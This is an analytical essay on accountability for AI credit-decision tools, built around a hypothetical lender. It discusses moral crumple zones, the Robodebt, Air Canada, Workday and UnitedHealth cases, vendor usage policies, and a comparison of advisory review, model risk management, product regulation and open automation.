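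McKinsey found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI scored 2.6 on average for maturity, against 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. The comparison is partly circular because governance is one of the five areas that make up the score. Companies that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI also scored higher and were more likely to report large profits from AI. But only companies with a lot of money can spend that much, and their profits from AI may just as easily have funded the governance as resulted from it.

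The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* goes further and suggests that hiring senior managers for AI governance "leads to fewer issues". The survey collected respondents' own accounts of their problems at one point in time, so it cannot show that hiring these managers reduced the problems. As with AI governance committees, larger budgets could also explain why organisations with such managers reported fewer issues. The report acknowledges a similar limitation elsewhere, noting that its data do not show whether organisations adopted AI or a governance programme first.

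Incidents matter more than maturity scores, but the incident figures are less encouraging. McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, while the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at about 8 per cent. This does not show that governance is useless, because 8 per cent of a sample of 500 is about 40 organisations, and chance alone could move the figure by two percentage points either way. Companies were also using AI more, so a steady share might mean that each use had become safer.

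Better governance can also raise the number of incidents an organisation reports, because the organisation finds more of them. If the lender never reread its reviewers' decisions, it might record a few complaints a month. In the first month of the senior panel's checks, it would learn that the tool had made about 456 errors. Its record would look far worse, although neither the tool nor the reviewers had changed.

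## Who answers when the advice is wrong?

Suppose the lender's senior panel rereads the file of the applicant who wanted a van and decides the refusal was wrong. The reviewer had accepted the tool's recommendation in under three minutes, without making the phone call that would have revealed the broken leg. Five parties contributed to the refusal.

| | What it knew | What it could have changed | Likely consequence |
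|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The estimate and the two lean months | This one decision, at the cost of a longer queue | A mistake on record, perhaps a lower bonus |
| System owner | Review times and the 1 per cent override rate | The screen, or whether the tool stayed in use | Questions from the head of lending |
| Accountable executive | A proper review takes 12 minutes and would need 17 reviewers, not four | Staffing, or the claim that staff decide | Questions from the directors, if they hear of the case |
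| Lender | All of this, but in separate departments | Everything except the provider's model | Complaints, compensation, a regulator's order |
| Provider | How the model treats gaps in income | The model and the warnings supplied with it | A claim from the lender under their contract |

Only the reviewer's name is on the file, although the reviewer had the least control over how the lender makes decisions. If blame should follow each person's contribution, as Bovens argues, most of it belongs to the executive who set the staffing. The reviewer still answers for some things, such as confirming that they had read the bank transactions when they had not opened them. If the reviewer had been given 12 minutes and the file had contained a hospital letter, they would also answer for the refusal.

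### The person nearest the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct display of the relevant water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. News reports nevertheless focused on human error.

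The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can also shift blame to the human operator. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. A lender creates a similar rule if it validates its tool separately and treats the reviewer as the safeguard against any remaining errors.

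Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer, not the operators. The operators could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software fault before the accidents became widely known. Elish's article concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

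### The case for a named person

The opposing concern is the problem of many hands, in which each of the five parties above can say that another is responsible. A person who expects to explain a decision also has a reason to examine it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion article, asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes: "not the committee, not the function, the human".

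Elish also considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, so the disagreement is mostly about which human. According to the American Banker article, a named person should be accountable for a system's continuing performance. At the lender, that would be the system owner or the executive, but many organisations name only the employee who clicks "accept".

*Accountability*, guidance for public bodies from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, keeps the agency or the relevant decision-maker responsible. It advises agencies to consider what information the decision-maker needs, whether they can disregard the AI's output and how they retain final discretion. A named reviewer with that information and authority can fairly answer for a decision, but naming someone who lacks them mainly gives the organisation a person to blame.

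### Robodebt and Air Canada

The Robodebt scheme, which ran in Australia from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was out of work for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they correctly claimed benefits. Staff used to investigate such mismatches before demanding money, but under Robodebt the recipient had to prove the calculation wrong.

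In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully establish a debt from averaged income alone. It later settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion, mostly by repaying or cancelling debts, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The Commission criticised senior officials and several ministers, including Scott Morrison, who rejected its findings about him. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct, but could not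 discipline those who had already left. In February 2025 the national anti-corruption commission reversed an earlier refusal and agreed to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a much smaller case. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, while another page on the website gave the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would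 comply. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning in this one would also make it hard for a lender to blame its software for a misleading refusal letter.

### Two providers of advice in US courts

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions and consider only qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

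In July 2024 the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could plausibly be an "agent" of its customers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). US discrimination law covers agents so that an employer cannot escape it by handing hiring to someone else. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court accepted the agent argument because Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

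In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and under the federal ban on disability discrimination. The disability claim alleges that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. The lender's model could do something similar when it counts two lean months against an applicant with a broken leg. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

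The other case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the health insurer UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Lokken's estate and other customers allege that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors.

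The insurer's parent company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps staff plan a patient's discharge and decide when to review the case. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 doctors decides, without relying on the tool.

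Even on that account, the estimate may influence when a coordinator asks whether care should end. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reporting that in 2023 the company set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the tool could still have shaped which cases reached a doctor, even if a doctor made every refusal.

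The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because the insurer's documents stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions". The court can therefore consider whether the insurer kept this promise without deciding what care each patient needed. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) sets out one way to measure the loss, as the amount customers overpaid for insurance because they did not receive the promised human review.

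A regulator could also treat the lender's statement that "our staff make every decision" as misleading, even if a refused applicant has no contract on which to sue.

No court has yet found UnitedHealth liable. Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the customers have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the lawsuit as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

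### Where the blame went

No court or inquiry in these four cases has mainly blamed a front-line employee. Australia paid compensation over Robodebt, and investigators criticised people near the top. Air Canada paid compensation for its chatbot's wrong advice. The US claimants are suing a software company and an insurer, not recruiters or nurses.

This does not refute Elish. People sue organisations partly because organisations can pay, and these harms emerged slowly, like those of the Therac-25. Lawsuits also do not show how employers treat their staff. If the reported target at UnitedHealth's subsidiary was real, care coordinators could be punished for departing from the tool's estimate long before any court considered who was responsible. The lender's reviewers face similar pressure when a default that follows their override is recorded beside their name.

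The cases offer mixed support for naming a responsible person. Ministers and department heads had clear formal responsibility for Robodebt. This did not stop an unlawful scheme, but it did let the Royal Commission ask particular people what they knew and when. In the nH Predict case, the company's defence relies partly on the doctors. That defence is good if the evidence shows that they judged each patient independently, but if it shows that they usually confirmed a decision already made, naming them will have concealed the role of the people who designed the process.

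The lender should therefore name someone at each level of control. The reviewer answers for how they used the time and information they had, the system owner for acting on warning signs, and the executive for the staffing and the decision to launch. The lender answers to the applicant for all of it, so the applicant does not have to work out which employee was at fault.

### What providers accept, and what they pass on

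A contract between the lender and its provider settles how they share the cost of a mistake, but it does not remove the lender's duties to applicants or regulators. In Singapore, for example, CNA reported that financial firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate.

Providers usually limit their liability by supplying the software without promising that its output is correct, making the customer responsible for checking it, and capping the damages they would pay. American Banker reports that the typical cap is 12 months of fees. It adds that since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, so a lender's insurance may not cover the remaining losses.

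Suppose the lender pays €20,000 a month for its tool, and a fault in the provider's model causes 300 wrongful refusals that cost the applicants €2,000 each. If the lender has to compensate them all, it owes €600,000. If the provider's liability is capped at 12 months' fees, the lender can recover at most €240,000 and bears at least €360,000 itself. Some providers of language models promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output, but that doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan.

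Usage policies add conditions on how customers may use a model. They would matter if the lender used a general-purpose language model to summarise files, recommend decisions or draft reasons for refusals. The table compares policies that three large providers published in 2025.

| Provider | High-stakes uses | Human review | Disclosure and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lists finance, including loan approvals, with law, health care, insurance, employment and housing | A qualified professional must review the advice or decision before it becomes final | Customers must disclose the use of AI when output goes directly to consumers, and answer for its accuracy |
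| OpenAI | Lists credit among the sensitive areas, with employment, housing, insurance and others | Bans automating high-stakes decisions in these areas without human review | Users must check output for accuracy before relying on it |
| Microsoft, enterprise AI services | Covers uses with serious effects on a person's legal or financial position or life opportunities | Requires appropriate human oversight of such decisions | Customers must disclose AI-generated content and answer for their own applications |

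Anthropic's wording is the most specific about who should review a decision, but the requirement applies to consumer-facing uses, so a recommendation that only loan officers see may fall outside it. OpenAI's terms for individual users go further than its general policy and prohibit using output about a person to make credit decisions about them. A loan officer who pastes an applicant's bank statements into a personal chatbot account could breach those terms as well as the lender's own rules.

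None of the three policies sets a minimum time for review or a rate at which reviewers must catch errors. A lender whose reviews take under three minutes could still claim to comply. The policies mostly protect the provider, which can suspend a customer for breaking them or argue that the customer misused the product. An applicant normally cannot enforce them.

A general-purpose provider can still reasonably leave much of the responsibility with the lender, because the provider cannot see the queue or the cut-off. The provider should answer for what only it can know, such as changes to the model and the types of case in which its tests found errors. The lender should ask for a contract that covers these, along with help in investigating complaints and a higher liability cap for faults in the model. A small lender may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, and must then count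 the uncovered loss as part of the tool's price. Providers also revise their policies often, so the lender should keep a dated copy of each version it accepted.

### The records behind an answer

The lender can explain the refusal to the van buyer only if it recorded events as they happened. Each missing record would leave a different question unanswered.

| Record | What the lender could not establish without it |
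|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a faulty version produced the 7 per cent estimate, and which other applicants it affected |
| Inputs | Whether the income really fell, or the software misread sick pay or used someone else's statements |
| Recommendation, with estimate and cut-off | Whether the reviewer followed the tool, and whether an 8 per cent cut-off would have changed its advice |
| Reviewer | Whom to ask, and whether that person had the training and authority to refuse |
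| Reasons | Whether anyone considered a temporary cause, and whether the letter gave the real grounds |
| Time spent | Whether the reviewer could have read the bank transactions at all |
| Appeal | Whether a different person looked again, what they found and whether anyone corrected the cause |

The lender has to store the inputs as they were on the day of the recommendation. If it keeps only a link to the applicant's current bank data, a later correction will make the original recommendation seem impossible to explain. A recorded time of 12 minutes shows only that the file was open for that long, since the reviewer may have been away from the desk. The reviewer's reasons are more informative if they mention a fact from the file, but they provide very little information if a language model drafted them and the reviewer clicked "confirm".

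These seven records describe one file in great detail, but the only decision-maker they identify is the reviewer or whoever heard the appeal. They don't show who set the number of reviewers, or what that person knew at the time. A lender that kept only this log would create a moral crumple zone, because its evidence would identify no one else who could be held responsible. It also needs the signed launch decision, the validator's warnings, the staffing calculation, reviewers' targets and bonuses, and the minutes of the governance committee.

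A US court has already treated such documents as relevant. The magistrate judge's *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) in the nH Predict case required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's aims, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to produce records of pay, evaluation and discipline for the staff who make recommendations on care, its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members. It did not have to produce the source code or the underlying data, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims.

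A lender might respond by recording less. That would be unwise, because if its reviewers did their work properly, the records are its best evidence that they did.

### Appeals that correct more than one file

At the lender, someone other than the first reviewer should handle appeals. That person should read the new evidence before seeing the tool's recommendation and be able to reverse the refusal without asking the lending department. The applicant should get a decision by a fixed date, because a van that arrives six months late may be no use to the business.

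The nH Predict case illustrates how an appeals process can fail. Medicare patients normally have to exhaust four levels of appeal before going to court. The insurer's customers allege that it issued a new refusal soon after a patient won, and paid the few claims that came near the last level, so that none reached a final ruling. The judge, who had to assume at that point that the allegations were true, found further appeals futile and let the customers sue without completing them.

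The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of the error rate. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" wrongly applies the figure for appealed refusals to all refusals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other refusals could be much lower. But the low appeal rate is not evidence that those refusals were right.

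If the lender's applicants behaved like that, about eight of the 4,000 people refused each month would appeal, and seven would win. If 5 per cent of all refusals were wrong, the lender would have wrongly refused 200 people and corrected seven of those decisions. The system owner should therefore look for the cause of the error behind each successful appeal. If the tool had counted the van buyer's sick pay as missing income, the lender could correct the same error for everyone else with sick pay, whether or not they had appealed.

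## How does the advisory-tool approach compare with other ways of governing AI?

The lender has so far treated its tool as an adviser and the reviewer as the person who decides. It could instead concentrate on controlling the model itself, as many banks do, a practice called model risk management. Product regulation requires the provider to show that a product is safe before selling it. The lender could also admit that the software decides, and give applicants rights against its decisions.

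### The case for treating AI as an adviser

Promise Akwaowo, an AI governance practitioner at Royal Mail Group, sets out the advisory-tool approach in an article for BCS, the UK's professional institute for IT. In this view, AI exists to help people do their work and should not take decisions for them. Software can identify patterns and suggest a course of action, but the professionals who use it remain responsible for the outcome.

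The advisory-tool approach fits existing law, so it needs no new theory of how software could be responsible. Courts and professional bodies already know how to judge a doctor who follows bad advice or a company that misleads a customer. The tribunal in the Air Canada case applied the ordinary law on careless statements to a chatbot's answer. Loan officers have always relied on credit files and colleagues' opinions while being responsible for the result, so a lender can treat an AI tool's score as one more opinion.

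The advisory-tool approach also lets people consider facts that nobody thought to give the model, such as the van buyer's broken leg. In the US child protection trial, social workers combined a risk score with what a caller had just told them, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries.

A less obvious advantage of the advisory-tool approach is that it applies immediately to any tool. A rule that loan officers answer for whatever they sign covers a chatbot released last week, even if the lender doesn't know anyone is using it. Under the other approaches, someone first has to identify the system, then test or classify it.

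### What the approach takes for granted

All this assumes that the reviewer can and will judge independently. At the lender, a proper review takes 12 minutes, so four reviewers are too few for the assumption to hold, though 17 might be enough. Even with enough time, reviewers may defer to the tool. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered fewer questions correctly when shown a wrong suggestion than when shown none.

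Akwaowo describes a recurring problem in which organisations treat AI outputs as decisions. For example, an automated claims process that assesses eligibility and replies within seconds may approve or reject claims without proper checks. Akwaowo recommends checkpoints where people review the evidence, staged launches, stress tests for periods of high demand, and a centre of excellence that combines technical, operational and risk expertise. This is good advice, but much of it concerns testing and limiting the system, so even Akwaowo's version of the advisory-tool approach draws on other ways of governing AI.

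Akwaowo's conclusion that responsibility should only ever lie "with the human in the loop" is harder to accept. Taken literally, it would make the reviewer answer for the executive's decision to employ only four reviewers, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. Responsibility can stay with humans without all of it falling on the reviewer who clicked "accept".

A defender of the approach could fairly reply that a two-minute review doesn't follow it, and that any method fails if people carry it out badly. But this failure is unusually hard to notice. A skipped validation test leaves a report missing, whereas when reviewers stop thinking, the queue gets shorter, the override rate falls and every file still has a name on it. A busy manager may see that as an improvement.

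### Controlling the model

Model risk management assumes that every model simplifies the world, so a model can be wrong, or right but misused. A bank using this approach controls how staff develop a model, has independent people validate it, and keeps checking it in use. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this method in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. A third federal regulator, the FDIC, adopted the guidance in 2017.

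Validation has three parts, which the lender could apply like this:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the data and method make sense, for example whether two lean months mean the same thing for a roofer as for a teacher.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether about 7 per cent of borrowers with a 7 per cent estimate really default.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether this remains true as the economy, the loans and the applicants change.

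Validators can find faults that no reviewer could. Among 100 borrowers with a true default risk of 7 per cent, anywhere from 2 to 12 could easily default by chance, so a loan officer can learn little from experience about whether the estimate is right. Among 2,000 such borrowers, between about 118 and 162 should usually default. If the true risk were 10 per cent, about 200 would default, and a validator would see the difference.

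The central principle of model risk management in banks is "effective challenge", which means that competent, objective people criticise the model and can get it changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the 2011 guidance made this depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus rises when the tool launches on time, and lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore even good reports.

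On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the shorter SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods, without the mathematical category, simple arithmetic or fixed rules that rest on no such theory |
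| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about change |
| Validators' independence | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Overrides | Discussed as part of validation | Not discussed |
| Most relevant to | Banks generally | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
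| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Excluded |

Orrick gives the old threshold as $1 billion, but Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, found no monetary threshold in the 2011 text.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

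In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the reasons for the change: supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and new technologies might need a different approach. Banks had also complained, and Orrick mentions feedback that examiners applied the 2011 text more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small community banks. A small bank with one purchased credit model probably did not need the same validation cycle as a global bank. But a regulator can relax the timetable without playing down the separation between those who build a model and those who test it, which gave effective challenge much of its strength.

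### Would the guidance reach the lender?

The lender's default estimate is a model under either definition, because it uses statistical theory to turn the applicant's data into a number. It is less clear whether the 6 per cent cut-off is also a model. Taken alone, it is a fixed rule with no theory behind it, so a bank could argue that it falls outside the new definition. Yet if the lender lowered it to 5 per cent, it would refuse another 600 people a month. The lender's validators should test the estimate and the cut-off together.

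The lender is also too small. If it approves 6,000 loans a month at an average of €20,000, it lends €120 million a month. Even if nobody repaid anything for five years, these loans would total €7.2 billion, far below the $30 billion mark. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually numerous or complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which covered this kind of tool.

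A deeper limitation of model risk management is that it focuses on the lender's losses. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed financial decisions. A wrongful refusal might cost the lender a few hundred euros in lost profit and the applicant €2,000 in lost work. The lender's loss clearly belongs in a model risk report, but the applicant's is included only if the applicant complains, sues or attracts a regulator's attention. A lender could therefore run an excellent model risk programme and still treat applicants badly, unless it adds their losses to its tests.

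### What US banks have for language models

The guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a lender's use of a language model to draft refusal letters. The agencies told banks to base suitable controls on their general risk management, and promised a request for information (a formal invitation to comment) "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

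Critics in the trade press quickly noticed the gap. The opinion article in American Banker objected that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks. Supervisors evidently agreed, and by June they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

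In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions. It follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Banks can classify each use by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency they transfer to the system and the degree of human oversight. In one example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

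The OCC's attention to consequences is sensible, but counting human oversight risks the same circularity as the "reliance" score in Singapore's draft, because a bank could cite its reviewers to avoid checks on their work. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework describes a human on the loop as someone with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene, and mentions operating volume as a factor in deciding how much human involvement a use needs. An examiner could challenge a bank on either ground if it had two people facing 10,000 files, and the bank would find the arrangement difficult to defend. But the framework sets no requirements for banks and says only that the principles of model risk management "may be instructive".

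### Making the provider prove the product

Product regulation moves the burden to the company that builds the system. If medical software in the US doesn't meet the criteria for exclusion from device law, its maker must state what it is for. Unless the device is low-risk, the maker usually also has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. After the sale, the maker must report serious harm and may have to recall the product.

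In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The software correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those without it. Because no doctor would check each image for errors, the trial had to show how accurate the software was on its own.

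The FDA requires less evidence for many other devices. Their makers have to show only that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. The amount of evidence behind a cleared device can therefore vary widely.

Product regulation would spare a lender from having to discover by itself, one refused applicant at a time, that a tool misreads sick pay. The provider has the training data and can test once for all its customers. Suppose proper evidence costs €3 million and the tool stays in use for five years. The cost per application is €5 if the provider has one customer of this lender's size, but 10 cents if it has 50. Product regulation therefore suits tools that many organisations buy, and it favours large providers.

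The European Union is applying a milder version to credit tools under the AI Act. The provider of a credit-scoring system has to test and document it, but assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before sale. A lender that builds its own tool is also the provider, so it has to satisfy itself that the tool is safe. In practice, that would be much like model risk management, with an authority able to request the documentation.

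The tool can also perform differently after the sale. A trial in ten clinics shows how software performs in clinics with similar patients and cameras, but not necessarily in others. Similarly, a credit model that worked for salaried borrowers in large cities may fail for seasonal workers elsewhere. General-purpose language models make this problem worse because product regulation depends on a stated purpose. The same model might translate a poem and summarise an applicant's bank statements, and its provider cannot test every possible use.

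### Letting the software decide, with rights for applicants

Open automation with rights drops the claim that a person decides. The lender would have to do five things instead:

1. Tell applicants before they apply that software decides most applications.
2. Test the tool on its own, with results by district, and use it only if it passes.
3. Give the specific reasons for each refusal.
4. Send objections to a person who can reverse the refusal.
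5. Trace each successful objection to its cause and look for others with the same problem.

UK law now generally permits this with safeguards, while the GDPR allows it only on narrower grounds.

The best argument for reviewing refusals when applicants object is that staff time goes where it is likely to do more good. By the senior panel's estimate, the lender's four reviewers spent 480 hours a month to prevent a net 20 errors. If one in twenty of the 4,000 refused applicants objected, and 10 per cent of those 200 had been wrongly refused, staff who judged the objections correctly would also fix 20 errors, in about 67 hours. The 10 per cent is a guess, but it may be low, because applicants know things about their own lives that the bank data do not contain.

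Automation also makes decisions easier to test. Two applicants with the same data get the same answer, so a validator can change one fact in a file and see whether the result changes. This test is much harder when the answer depends partly on which reviewer handled the file and how tired they were.

But a right to object helps only people who use it. Very few patients allegedly did in the nH Predict case, and people who are ill, busy or unsure of their English may be the least likely to try. Nobody objects to being approved, so an appeals process will hardly ever find borrowers given loans they could not afford. Rights to object also cannot replace the second item on the list, as Robodebt showed when it left recipients to disprove an unsound calculation.

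Some people also object on moral grounds that a decision with serious effects should come from somebody who could have decided otherwise, even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Better testing would not answer this objection. A lender can respect it by offering a human decision to anyone who asks for one, but not by having an employee merely click to approve the software's decision in every case.

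### The four approaches side by side

The costs in the table exclude the price of the tool, which is the same in each case. They are based on an assumed cost of €5,000 a month for each reviewer, as before, and €7,000 for each of the lender's two validators.

| | Advisory tool | Model risk management | Product regulation | Open automation with rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where control sits | With the reviewer, file by file | With validators and whoever approves the model | With the provider and the regulator, before sale | With those who test the tool and those who hear objections |
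| Who must prove what | The lender, that reviewers really judge | Developers, to validators, that the model works for its purpose | The provider, that the product is safe for its stated use | The lender, that the tool can decide alone and that objections work |
| Cost per application | €8.50 with 17 reviewers, €2 with four | €1.40 | 10 cents across 50 lenders, €5 for one | About €1.70, including validation |
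| Typical failure | Reviewers agree with everything | A sound model used badly, or harm that never reaches the bank's accounts | The product changes, or customers use it differently | The people it harms do not object |
| Fit with language models | Covers any tool at once, but fluent text is easy to accept | Principles carry over, though SR 26-2 excludes generative AI | Poor for general-purpose models, better for a product with one purpose | Poor unless the lender can test the output and give true reasons |

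If the business grew to 100,000 applications a month, the cost of validation by the same two people would fall to 14 cents per application, while proper review would still cost €8.50. The advisory-tool approach probably decays into the four-reviewer version so often because its total cost rises with every application, which managers introduced the tool partly to prevent.

Open automation stays cheaper than full review even if many people object. If all 4,000 refused applicants asked for a human review and each review took 20 minutes, the lender would need about eleven reviewers. Including validation, the cost would be about €7 per application, compared with €8.50 for full review. Each objection would also get more time than the 12 minutes of a normal review.

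### Where they combine

The approaches control different things, so they compete less than the table suggests. The AI Act already combines product regulation with human oversight by giving duties to both providers and deployers. Under SR 26-2, banks are expected to validate bought-in models even when the vendor keeps the code secret. A provider's evidence therefore does not replace the bank's own tests, but it makes them less expensive if the bank can see it.

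Validation is the natural base for the lender, since the other approaches all work badly with a faulty model. The lender could then openly automate the clear cases and keep human review for files where a person is likely to have information that the tool lacks, such as those with missing data, a recent illness or an estimate near the cut-off. Those reviewers would be able to treat the tool's output as advice in the full sense, because they would have time to disagree with it.

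A language model that drafts refusal letters needs a different mixture of controls. The lender cannot validate it the way it validates a default estimate, because the model produces no single number to compare with later outcomes. But the lender can automatically check each draft against the stored factors and hold back any letter that mentions a reason the credit model did not use. The person reviewing letters under the advisory rule then has less to check and can do it in the time available.

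### Where they conflict

The most dangerous conflict arises when each control relies on another. Suppose the lender's policy is that no more than 3 per cent of final decisions may be wrong. The validator finds that the tool errs in 456 of 10,000 cases, or 4.6 per cent. Because the process includes human review, the validator assumes that reviewers catch half of these errors and add none. That leaves 228 errors, or 2.3 per cent, so the tool passes.

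In reality, the reviewers catch 60 errors and add 40, so 436 of the final decisions, or 4.4 per cent, are wrong. The reviewers accept most recommendations because they know the tool has passed validation, while the validator is relying on the reviewers. The file contains the validator's signed report and a reviewer's name.

The old guidance, SR 11-7, would not necessarily have exposed this. It called for banks to analyse overrides, but treated a high override rate as a sign that the model might need revision. Reviewers who agreed with everything would have produced a low rate, which would have looked reassuring. The lender's validator should therefore test the tool alone first, and then give credit for human review only to the extent that its effect has been measured using planted errors and the senior panel. That measurement no longer applies if the lender later cuts the number of reviewers.

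The advisory-tool approach can also get in the way of applicants' rights. A lender that insists "our staff make every decision" has little reason to provide the safeguards for automated decisions, just as the UK employers saw no need for them in recruitment. The lender could avoid this problem by giving every refused applicant the reasons and a way to reach a person, however the law classifies the decision. Its refusal letters already contain the reasons, and providing access to a person would cost about 28 cents per application at the earlier rate of objections.

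Product regulation can discourage a lender from fixing faults that local validation finds. Suppose the validator finds that the tool overstates the risk of default in one district. Good model risk management calls for an adjustment. But the provider has tested the single version it sells to 50 lenders, and under the AI Act a lender that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

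For medical devices, the FDA partly addresses this by letting a maker describe certain future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new application. The lender could ask for similar terms in its contract, such as a permitted range for adjusting estimates by district and the test results that would justify using it. Until then, it can have people decide the affected applications without the tool. In a district with 1,000 applications a month, that would take 200 hours of review, or two of the district's four reviewers.

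## What changes when the system acts as well as advises?

Lenders are more likely to hand loan approval over to software gradually, through a series of seemingly sensible improvements to a tool that only gives advice, than through a single formal decision.

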